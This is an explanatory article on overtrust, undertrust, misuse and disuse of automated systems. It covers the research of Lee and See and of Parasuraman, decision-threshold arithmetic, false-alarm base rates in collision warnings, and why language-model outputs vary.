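# Overtrust and Undertrust in Automated Systems

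## What overtrust, undertrust, misuse and disuse mean

Overtrust means trusting an automated system more than its abilities justify, and undertrust means trusting it less than they justify. A driver who follows a navigation app onto a flooded road, past a sign that warns of the flood, trusts the app too much. A tenant who takes the battery out of a smoke alarm because it goes off whenever someone makes toast probably trusts the alarm too little. The driver discovers the mistake within minutes, but the tenant may never discover theirs, because the disabled alarm makes no difference unless there is a fire. Researchers in ergonomics have studied both failures since the 1980s, first among industrial plant operators and pilots, and later among drivers, doctors, lawyers and other users of artificial intelligence (AI).

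### Definitions and where they come from

Automation is technology that selects information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. Examples include autopilots, collision warnings and chatbots that draft contracts. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system or acting on its output.

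Overtrust is trust that exceeds a system's capabilities. Undertrust is trust that falls short of them, and Lee and See call it distrust, as do many older texts. Both are attitudes, while misuse and disuse are behaviors. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting, ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped.

Misuse here means relying on automation when it performs poorly, whatever the user's intent. A conscientious nurse who accepts a wrong dose from an infusion pump may well be misusing the pump, while a swindler who writes fake invoices with a chatbot is not misusing it in this sense if the chatbot is good at writing invoices. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example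 of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected the automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

Researchers were studying operators' trust before these terms were in use. The US Army report *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) lists Bonnie Muir, who wrote in 1987, among the first to do so. Muir drew on research into trust between people and expected operators to trust automation that was predictable and dependable. She also expected their trust to fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly.

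Ten years later, Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect, commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which matters when assigning blame. If a hospital installs a monitor that beeps at everything and nurses mute it, the muting is disuse, but whoever chose the settings is largely at fault.

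### The four outcomes of a single recommendation

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and a person either follows or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Correct reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses the two error terms in this way. Some experimenters define over-reliance more narrowly. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams answered questions with AI help, it includes only cases in which people gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

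It is better to distinguish over-reliance from misuse and under-reliance from disuse. In the table, over-reliance and under-reliance describe a single decision judged with hindsight, while misuse and disuse describe a way of using a system. Many writers treat the terms in each pair as synonyms. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that explain their output, does so. Dzindolet and colleagues describe misuse and disuse by reference to a rational decision maker, who relies on an aid when doing so brings the largest gains or the smallest losses. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in those circumstances, and misuse is relying on it when one would do better alone.

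An example shows how far the two judgements can diverge. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 times in 100, while its user would do worse alone and cannot tell the aid's good answers from its bad ones. A user who follows it every time gets 90 answers right and over-relies ten times. If the user instead rejects ten recommendations at random to try to avoid those errors, about nine of the rejected recommendations will have been right. The user then gets about 82 answers right, with about nine over-reliances and nine under-reliances. So if the two errors are equally harmful, following the aid every time is not misuse, even though the user over-relies whenever the aid is wrong. Lee and See make the general point that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though it will sometimes lead to a wrong outcome.

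Not everyone would call that user's behaviour appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* uses a stricter standard that requires people to be able to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, someone who accepts everything from an accurate system gets good results but is merely complying. Both standards are useful, since the stricter one describes a skill worth having and the decision maker's standard guides people who do not yet have it.

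Disuse in the decision maker's sense is easiest to see when people know how good the aid is. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment in which college students learned, after 200 trials, that an automated aid had made half as many errors as they had. Even so, 67% chose to ignore its decisions.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, using a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In this model, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore does not always lead to use. An operator may trust an aid and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, an ambulance dispatcher with six calls waiting may accept a suggested route that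 she distrusts because she has no time to work out her own.

People also weigh their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves. Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid whose errors lowered trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. The errors were no worse in the familiar city, but drivers there had, or thought they had, a better alternative to the aid.

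In an experiment set in a simulated military command post, Daly (2002), *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, varied participants' trust in the automation and their workload. Those who trusted the automation more used it more, but the results suggested that a heavy task load weakened the link between trust and use.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found that trust did not predict how much 17 military aviators used automation. The aviators completed four sessions on a simulator that required several tasks at once, and they could hand any of four tasks to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Separate questionnaires measured their general readiness to trust technology and their trust in this particular system, and neither predicted use. When the aviators felt overloaded,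 they more often followed a prompt to switch the automation on. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, so its evidence that workload matters is stronger than its evidence that trust does not.

Organisational researchers often define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. Lee and See rejected that definition because it mixes trust up with the other things that move people to act, but Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) understandably but mistakenly credit them with it in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*. Willingness is close to action, so a researcher who measures it will tend to overlook the operator who trusts a system but leaves it off, or the dispatcher who distrusts a system but uses it anyway.

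Behavior alone therefore does not show how much someone trusts a system. A crew that lets a faulty autopilot keep flying may have trusted it too much, or may have been too busy to check it. Better training on the autopilot's limits would help in the first case, but an overloaded crew needs fewer tasks.

### Trust plotted against capability

Lee and See graphed trust against capability, with what the automation can do on the horizontal axis and how much a person trusts it on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability along the diagonal, and calibration is how close a person's trust is to that line. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and may lead to misuse, while undertrust lies below it and may lead to disuse. If a spam filter sorts 90 messages in 100 correctly, a user who expects 99 is above the line and a user who expects 60 is below it. A person who trusts a bad system very little is as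 well calibrated as one who trusts a good system a great deal.

Lee and See use the term resolution for how much trust changes with capability from one system to another, which calibration at one point shows little about. Resolution is poor when a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust, so that the person's line on the graph is nearly flat. Robohub, a robotics news site, described an experiment at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that produced roughly this pattern. Participants memorised images and then picked them out from similar ones with the help of an automated aid, which was very reliable for some people and much less so for others. They tended to undertrust the highly reliable aids and overtrust the highly unreliable ones, though the match improved with experience. Because a flat line like this crosses the diagonal near the middle, the group's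 average trust could look about right even if most members trusted their aids too much or too little.

The third idea is specificity, which has two forms. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts the parts of a system separately. A driver with high functional specificity might trust a car to keep its distance on a motorway but not to read a temporary speed limit. The classic laboratory study used a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which participants could run by hand or leave to an automatic controller. When one controller developed a fault, participants lost trust in it but not in similar, independent controllers. Here too, behaviour lagged behind trust. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, participants seldom changed how they divided the work between themselves and the controllers during a session, even after a failure.

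Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows a system's capability from moment to moment, for instance when fog degrades a camera. It is rarely perfect, because trust takes time to adjust. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can account for how operators' trust changes after a fault, with the largest effect coming immediately and the rest decaying exponentially. The simplest equation of that type would be dT/dt = (C − T)/τ, where T is trust, C is capability on the same scale, and τ is a time constant that is larger for people who adjust more slowly. Suppose trust and capability are both 95, and capability suddenly drops to 75. Trust is then 20 points too high, and after one time constant it is still about 7 points too high. If an engineer fully repairs the system at that moment, trust becomes about 13 points too low. A fault and its repair can thus make the same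 person overtrust a system and then undertrust it, even without a bias in either direction.

Lee and See also describe a feedback loop that can sustain both overtrust and undertrust. People watch a highly trusted system less closely, so they may miss its occasional faults and come to trust it even more. Operators don't use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it. How little they learn depends on the type of automation. An operator can ignore an aid that marks possible targets on a screen and still notice how often it is right. But an operator can see how well a controller runs a pump only while it is running the pump, so disuse removes the evidence that would correct the operator's distrust.

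### The same terms in research on AI

Researchers developed these terms for control rooms and cockpits and now apply them to AI with little change. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works at a New York appellate court, uses them to analyse what courts and bar associations ask of lawyers who draft documents with AI. Overtrust is a well-known problem in legal work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a court sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that did not exist, and a public database now lists more than 2,200 incidents involving AI fabrications.

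Williams translates each professional duty into Lee and See's terms. The duty to understand a tool's limits corresponds to calibration. The duty to check its output in proportion to the task corresponds to functional specificity, since the lawyer must know which tasks the tool does well. The duty to review a draft before filing it corresponds to the decision whether to rely on the tool. The documents that impose these duties do not mention trust, which Williams finds understandable because law regulates conduct, not attitudes. Even careful review will miss some errors, because a reviewer can look up the citations in a draft but nothing in it points to a controlling precedent that the tool left out. In 2024 a task force of the state bar association also raised the possibility of a duty to use AI, under which a lawyer could be at fault for disuse of a helpful tool.

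Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think the idea of matching trust to capability has been applied too broadly to AI. Trust can be said to match capability only if someone can tell when the system's output is correct, the standard of correctness stays fixed, and the goals and options are settled in advance. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take in fog, with a storm coming. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it. The hiker follows it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust matched the tool's capability, but the decision was still bad because length was the wrong thing to ask about.

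Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and most of the older applications involve such problems. Someone can check afterwards whether there was high ground ahead when a cockpit warning sounded, or how many units a shop sold in the month of the forecast. The objection applies more strongly to a chatbot's advice on whether to change careers, because no later event settles whether the advice was right, and the conversation may itself change what the person wants. An observer then cannot fill in the columns of the four-outcome table, and so cannot say which of the two errors, if either, the person has made.

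## Theory: how to compare the cost of misuse and disuse

Someone who can mark each piece of advice right or wrong can also count the two kinds of error and assign a cost to each. The claim that disuse costs as much as misuse can then mean three things, each of which needs different evidence.

### Three meanings of the claim

The claim may mean that one error of each kind does the same harm. That is true in a quiz where people lose one point for either accepting a wrong hint or rejecting a correct one. It is rarely true elsewhere. For example, a pilot who obeys a false warning to climb wastes some fuel, but may hit a mountain by ignoring a real one.

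The claim may instead mean that misuse and disuse do the same total harm across all users over some period. Each total is the number of errors multiplied by the average harm, so the totals can match even when the harm per error differs greatly. If a firm loses £10,000 each time it follows bad advice and £10 each time it rejects good advice, the totals are equal when it rejects good advice a thousand times as often as it follows bad advice. Testing this claim requires both counts and both average harms, but few organisations record the good advice their staff rejected.

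The weakest version of the theory is that misuse and disuse can both do harm. For disuse, this requires only that people sometimes lose something by rejecting advice that would have helped them. Even this is easy to neglect in practice. A hospital that logs every injury caused by following its software, but none caused by overriding it, is in effect treating overrides as harmless.

An experiment reported by Dzindolet and colleagues shows that misuse can have the higher error rate while disuse causes more errors in total. Students viewed about 200 slides of army terrain for three quarters of a second each and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A "contrast detector" gave its own answer first, and it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The students erred in 27% of cases when the detector was wrong and in 13% when it was right, so the researchers concluded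 that misuse was more likely. But the detector was right more often than it was wrong, so students had more chances to reject good advice. The table applies both averages to every group as simple proportions.

| Detector's accuracy | Errors per 100 slides from following wrong advice | Errors per 100 slides from rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11 | 8 |
| 75% | 7 | 10 |
| 90% | 3 | 12 |

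On these figures, students with the best detector made about four times as many errors through under-reliance as through over-reliance, although they were twice as likely to make an error on a slide where the detector was wrong as on one where it was right.

### The rule for a single decision

Let *p* be the chance that a piece of advice is right, given everything the person knows at the time, including their own view. Let *W* be the extra harm from following the advice rather than rejecting it if it is wrong. Let *R* be the extra harm from rejecting the advice rather than following it if it is right.

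Following the advice does harm only if it is wrong, so the expected cost of following, meaning the average over many similar occasions, is (1 − *p*)*W*. The expected cost of rejecting it is *pR*. Following is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*W* < *pR*, which rearranges to

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *R*).

If the two errors are equally harmful, a person should follow any advice that is more likely right than wrong, so the threshold is one half. If following wrong advice is nine times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the threshold rises to 0.9. This is roughly the case when a program offers to delete a folder because it looks like a duplicate. The threshold falls to 0.1 if rejecting right advice is nine times as harmful as following wrong advice, which is why people sensibly carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is modest.

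Doctors have used the same rule since Pauker and Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the rule that a doctor who can do no more tests should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). Here *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Writing *R* for *B* and *W* for *H* gives the threshold above.

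Both *W* and *R* are differences between two costs, and it is easy to use the wrong number. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, a paper on medical statistics, gives an example in which an undetected disease costs 95, a detected and treated one costs 15, an unneeded intervention costs 5, and leaving a healthy person alone costs nothing. *R* is 80, not 95, because the disease still costs 15 when it is treated. *W* is 5, so the doctor should intervene when the risk is above 5/85, or about 6%.

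How bad each error is also depends on who is judging it. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment relative to the harms of disease. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 1% of the people who take it, and halves a 20% risk of a dangerous clot in those who have the disease. A patient who thinks bleeding and clots are equally bad should take the drug if the chance of disease is above 10%. A patient who thinks bleeding is twice as bad should take it only if the chance is above 20%. If the second patient refuses the drug at a 15% chance of disease, a doctor who doesn't know how the patient weighs the harms could easily mistake the refusal for disuse.

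The rule also shows what follows from treating one of the errors as harmless. If *R* is zero, the threshold is 1, so nobody should follow advice that has any chance of being wrong. If *W* is zero, the threshold is 0, so people should follow any advice that might be right.

### A symmetrical example and what upsets it

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80 times in 100. If they ignore an aid that is right 90 times, they make 20 errors instead of 10, so this disuse adds 10 errors. If they follow an aid that is right 70 times, they make 30 errors instead of 20, so this misuse also adds 10.

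Whether a person follows an aid matters only when the two disagree. If their errors are independent, the person and the better aid disagree on 26 questions in 100, and the aid is right on 18 of those. Ignoring it therefore loses 18 correct answers and avoids 8 errors, a net loss of 10. The person and the weaker aid disagree on 38 questions, and the aid is right on only 14, so following it loses 24 correct answers and avoids 14 errors, also a net loss of 10.

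This balance shifts quickly when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose the person is a surgeon, the aid recommends an operation every time they disagree, and a needless operation does twice the harm of withholding a needed one. Ignoring the better aid then causes 18 units of harm and prevents 16, a net harm of 2. Following the weaker aid causes 48 and prevents 14, a net harm of 34. If withholding a needed operation instead does twice the harm of a needless one, ignoring the better aid causes a net harm of 28. Following the weaker aid prevents a net 4 units of harm, so the surgeon who follows it is not misusing it, even though it is less accurate than she is.

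Frequency matters just as much. If an office uses the weak aid for 100 questions a week and ignores the strong one on 10,000, the misuse adds 10 errors and the disuse adds 1,000. The gap in ability between the person and the aid also matters. Someone who would get 60 of 100 questions right alone gets 39 fewer right by ignoring an aid that would get 99 right. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found that people made poor use of help in those conditions. The study gave 127 participants a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and compared their results with the best possible use of the aid. Participants always fell short, but they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

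The person may also catch some of the aid's errors. Someone using the weaker aid needs to catch and correct only 10 of its 30 errors to do as well as they would alone, and if they catch 15 they get 85 answers right. Each right answer they reject by mistake cancels one catch. This skill reduces the harm of following a poor aid, but it doesn't help someone who has switched off a good one. It also depends on people knowing their own strengths. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI* (2026) describes a study in its journal *Management Science*, which found that workers gained most from AI when they understood their own strengths and limitations.

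Checking advice takes effort, however, even when the advice is right. If a check takes effort *C* and always reveals the truth, it is worth doing only when *C* is less than both (1 − *p*)*W* and *pR*. With *W* and *R* both at 10 and *C* at 1, a person should reject the advice without checking if *p* is below 0.1, follow it without checking if *p* is above 0.9, and check in between. If *C* is 5 or more, checking is never worthwhile. Pauker and Kassirer derived a similar pair of thresholds for doctors deciding whether to withhold treatment, test, or treat at once, and allowed for tests that are unreliable or risky. If verifying a chatbot's summary takes as long as reading the document, a person who needs to be certain loses nothing by ignoring the chatbot.

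### An alarm for a rare hazard

The alarm in this example seems very accurate because it sounds on 99% of occasions with a hazard and on only 1% of those without one. A hazard is present on 1 occasion in 1,000, which is the base rate. Over 100,000 occasions, the alarm gives these results:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| **No hazard** | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

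Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are true, or about 1 in 11. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any alarm. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of hazards that the alarm detects and *f* the share of safe occasions on which it sounds, the chance that an alarm is true is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

which here is 0.00099/(0.00099 + 0.00999), or about 0.09. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are so many more safe occasions on which a false alarm can occur. Silence, by contrast, is very informative: when this alarm is silent, the chance of a hazard is only about 1 in 99,000.

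An alarm that is wrong ten times out of eleven may still be worth responding to every time. Suppose that ignoring a real hazard costs 1,000 and responding needlessly costs 1. Ignoring an alarm then costs an average of 0.09 × 1,000, or about 90, while responding costs 0.91 × 1, or about 0.9. The alarm's chance of being true is about 90 times the threshold *W*/(*W* + *R*), which is 1/1,001. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out, but a false one is a small inconvenience and the system saves lives.

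Over the 100,000 occasions, someone who obeys every alarm loses 999 to needless responses and 1,000 to the single missed hazard. Someone who ignores every alarm and takes no other precaution loses 100,000. For anyone who obeys the alarm, following wrong advice is by far the more common error, but the loss from disuse is 50 times as large.

### Collision warnings

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) trace much disuse to designers who balance false alarms against missed hazards without accounting for how often hazards occur (the base rate). *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) examines the consequences for devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Engineers had built systems with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the warnings would be true.

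Parasuraman and Hancock repeated the calculation in a chapter of *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), edited by Scerbo and Mouloua. They used signal detection theory, which describes a detector as a sensor with a cut-off. The warning sounds whenever a reading passes the cut-off. Readings tend to be higher when a collision is coming, but they overlap with those from ordinary traffic. The detector's sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average reading before a collision and the average reading in ordinary traffic, measured in standard deviations. A better sensor reduces both missed collisions and false alarms, whereas moving the cut-off reduces one and increases the other.

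With a *d*′ of 5, a cut-off that allows false alarms on 0.5% of safe occasions detects 99.23% of impending collisions. If a collision is impending on 1 occasion in 1,000, about 1 warning in 6 is true. If one is impending on 1 occasion in 10,000, only about 1 warning in 50 is true. Lowering the cut-off to detect 99.9% of collisions would then reduce this to 1 in 286.

Parasuraman and Hancock estimated a realistic base rate using data from Interstate 40 in Albuquerque, where road detectors recorded the speed and spacing of 35,689 pairs of vehicles. A simulation from these data estimated 173 crashes for every million times the vehicle in front stopped. At that rate, even if a system detected 99.99% of impending collisions and gave false alarms on only 0.01% of safe occasions, only about two in three of its alarms would be correct. The true base rate of dangerous moments is uncertain because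 the drivers on that road were already braking and swerving to avoid crashes, so Parasuraman and Hancock used the crash estimate as a first approximation.

They concluded that more than half of all warnings should be true if drivers are to heed them, and that designers should raise the cut-off until they are. For the system with a *d*′ of 5 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, they calculated the cut-off that would make 80% of warnings true. Their model implies that this setting would reduce false alarms from 0.5% to about 0.02% of safe occasions, but increase the share of impending collisions missed from less than 1% to about 7%.

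Whether that is a good exchange depends on how drivers respond to the warnings. Suppose again that an unheeded hazard costs 1,000 and a needless response costs 1. If drivers obey every warning, the original setting costs about 1,270 over 100,000 occasions and the stricter one about 7,230. But if drivers ignore about 6% of the warnings at the original setting and none at the stricter one, the two cost the same. If they ignore more than that at the original setting, the stricter one costs less. Requiring most warnings to be true therefore makes sense if drivers are expected to ignore less reliable ones, although a driver who followed the decision rule would respond to far less reliable warnings. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a more general result by Sorkin and Woods, who showed in 1985 that the cut-off at which an aid performs best alone may not be best for the aid and its user together.

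### Why people ignore alarms, and when they are right to

Ignoring the alarm in the example costs 100 times as much as responding, but operators can learn little about this from their daily work. After ten alarms, about 39% of operators will not have had a true one. Each false alarm interrupts their work immediately, while the benefit of responding to a true one is that an accident does not happen. In many workplaces, the accident would harm passengers or patients rather than the operator, so ignoring the alarm may have minor consequences for the operator but serious ones for others. Laboratory studies have repeatedly found that people respond more slowly to alarms that are often false, or stop responding.

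An operator who cannot tell true alarms from false ones should respond to all of them or to none, depending on whether the probability that an alarm is true is above or below the threshold. But *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes how many people instead use probability matching, which means they match their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If they believe that 80% of alarms are true, they follow about 80% of them. With equal stakes, someone who follows all of those alarms is right 80 times in 100, while someone who matches is right only 68 times. For the alarm that is true once in eleven times, matching would mean answering about 9% of alarms, at an average cost of about 82 per alarm, compared with 0.9 for answering every alarm.

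Letting users set the alarm threshold themselves may not solve the problem. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) found that users often cannot identify the best setting, partly because they react strongly to false alarms and partly because the information they need is hard to collect.

There are still good reasons to ignore some alarms. In the example, ignoring the alarm would be the better choice if a needless response cost more than about 99, perhaps because it meant shutting down a reactor or braking hard in front of a lorry. An alarm may also be true but redundant, as when a collision warning sounds after the driver has begun to brake, and ignoring it then does no harm.

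Some searches find so few real hazards that almost any response to an alarm is wasteful. Scientific American reports a rough estimate by the security writer Bruce Schneier that a system for detecting terrorist plots could produce tens of millions of false alarms for each real plot. Investigating every alarm would be worthwhile only if missing a plot were tens of millions of times as costly as a needless investigation.

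The operator may also know something that the alarm does not detect. Suppose that the tenant's smoke alarm, which goes off over toast, is also right only one time in eleven. The tenant looks into the kitchen and sees a smoking toaster but no flames. If that sight is a thousand times as likely with a false alarm as with a real fire, the chance of a fire falls to about 1 in 10,000. This is well below the threshold of 1 in 1,001, so the tenant can reasonably stay and open a window. Taking out the battery is a different decision, because it also silences later alarms that would sound when the tenant is asleep and there is no toast to explain them.

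The figure of 90 for ignoring an alarm assumes that the operator then does nothing, but people often have another way of spotting the hazard. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares the human with the automation by expected value, using each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of the outcomes, and the base rate of hazards. Suppose a watchful operator working alone detects 90% of hazards and reacts needlessly on 0.1% of safe occasions. If a missed hazard costs 1,000, then over 100,000 occasions the operator's own judgement costs about 10,100 and obeying the alarm costs about 2,000, so ignoring the alarm is disuse. If a missed hazard costs only 10, the operator's judgement costs about 200 and obeying the alarm about 1,000, so the operator is right to ignore it.

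### What a rational decision maker could have known

These comparisons all fit the definition Dzindolet and colleagues use, in which misuse and disuse are departures from what a rational decision maker would do. Applying the definition requires *p*, *W* and *R*, and the person making the decision may know none of them.

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three ways operators go wrong. They may not realise that they can choose between the machine and their own judgement, they may misjudge how well each option would serve them, or they may knowingly choose the worse option. The third clearly departs from the rational standard, but operators who misjudge the options may have reasoned well from poor information.

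In another experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, some students received accurate counts of their own errors and the detector's after finishing the slide task. Students then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten random slides, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer. Even among students who learned that the detector had done far better, 81% chose their own answers. This is a very clear case of disuse, though the sums were small. A student who was right 80% of the time, with a detector that was right 90% of the time, gave up about 50 cents on average.

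Outside the laboratory, nobody tells users how accurate they and the aid are. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, an aid is right 90% of the time, and the person has seen both tested on the same 25 questions. If their errors are independent, the aid will look worse than the person about one time in nine by chance. A user who drops the aid on that evidence will get ten more answers wrong in every hundred on average, but a rational decision maker with the same 25 results might have dropped it too. It takes about 100 questions for the real difference in accuracy to be twice the typical chance variation.

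Rare hazards make the problem much worse. If only 1 in 50 collision warnings is true, a driver would have to hear roughly 500 warnings to get ten true ones, and might have to ignore some of those ten to learn the consequences. An investigator with records from thousands of cars could calculate the right response and classify the driver's behaviour as disuse, even though the driver had no way to make the same calculation.

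## Theory: when a system that sometimes errs is expected never to err

When a user has seen only a few of a system's results, how much weight they give one error depends partly on what kind of system they think it is. A deterministic system, such as a pocket calculator, always gives the same output for the same input. A stochastic system's output depends partly on chance, so its quality is a success rate, such as 99 right answers in 100. The deterministic standard is the expectation that a working system is always right, and therefore that one error means it is broken. Someone who applies this standard to a system that is right 99% of the time will trust it slightly too much until its first error and far too little afterwards.

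### Varying outputs, error rates and unpredictable events

Variation in a system's output is different from error. A chatbot asked five times for the capital of France may word the answer in five ways and be right each time. A spam filter that marks every message as harmless always gives the same output but misses all the spam.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measure repeatability and accuracy separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They study AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

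Some errors occur because nobody could have predicted the event. Suppose a disease returns in 30% of patients, and nothing that doctors can measure distinguishes those patients from the rest. The most accurate program predicts that the disease will not return in anyone, and it is wrong 30% of the time. Predicting a return for a random 30% of patients would add errors, as probability matching does with alarms.

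These errors can look the same to a user who cannot tell beforehand which answers will be wrong, but their remedies differ. An engineer can make a program give the same answer whenever it gets the same input, and more data may lower its error rate, but neither would help predict who relapses.

Programs that learn from examples usually have an error rate even if nothing random happens while they run. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain that such a program fits a function to its training examples and then outputs whatever those examples make most likely. It can do very well on average and still be wrong in any given case. In one of their examples, a language model was given a riddle in which a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", refuses to operate on his son. Asked who the surgeon was, the model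 said the boy's mother. That is the answer to the well-known version of the riddle, which is common on the web and does not mention that the surgeon is the father. Chance had little to do with this error, and the model might well have repeated it if asked again.

### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the process with a customer-service agent that has four possible next steps. The model gives each step a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

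*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*),

where *zᵢ* is the score of option *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature. In their example, looking up the order scores 2.5, passing the case to a human 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and refusing the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, these become probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The software then draws one option at random, so in about a third of runs the agent does something other than look up the order. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of a look-up to 87%, and raising it to 2 lowers the chance to 45%. Each choice affects everything that comes after it, so one different token can lead to a different refund decision.

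The random draw comes from a formula that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Engineers can therefore repeat a run exactly if they control the seed and everything else that affects the calculation.

At a temperature of zero the software takes the highest-scoring token, yet answers may still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. The order matters because computers round. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. The effect persists, and *How Much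 Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes it as large enough to invalidate model tests that ignore it.

Engineers can remove this variation too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that makes the calculation independent of the number of requests. The amount of variation in a model's answers is therefore partly a design choice. But a model that repeats itself exactly will also repeat its mistakes, and Hydari and Iqbal warn against confusing determinism with quality.

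### Quitting at the first error

Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in 100 uses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Half of users will have seen an error by their 69th use, and almost all by their 1,000th. A user who quits at the first error will therefore almost certainly abandon the system if they use it for long enough.

The effect of abandoning the system after an error depends on what people use instead. If the system errs 1% of the time, someone who uses it for 1,000 decisions can expect about 10 errors. Someone who quits at the first error will do so after about 100 uses on average. If they then rely on their own judgement, and it is wrong 5% of the time, they can expect about 46 errors in total.

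A person who held their own judgement to the same standard would abandon it even sooner, after about 20 decisions. Quitting at the first error therefore leads people to a worse alternative mainly when they judge the machine more strictly than its replacement or don't notice the replacement's errors. Psychologists call the belief that machines perform almost perfectly the "perfect automation schema", and have run many experiments on how people react when they see a machine err.

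The rule works better for comparing two systems. Suppose someone runs the 99% system alongside one that is right 95% of the time, and drops whichever is first to make an error that the other avoids. They will keep the better system about five times in six, which is reasonable for such a crude test, but they must be able to see both systems' errors.

Quitting also distorts what people believe about the system they left. A user who leaves after an error on the tenth use has seen an error rate of 10%, and one who leaves after an error on the 200th has seen a rate of 0.5%. If everyone quits the 99% system at its first error, these observed rates average about 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate. The users who saw an error earliest have the fewest results to judge from, and because they quit, they get no more.

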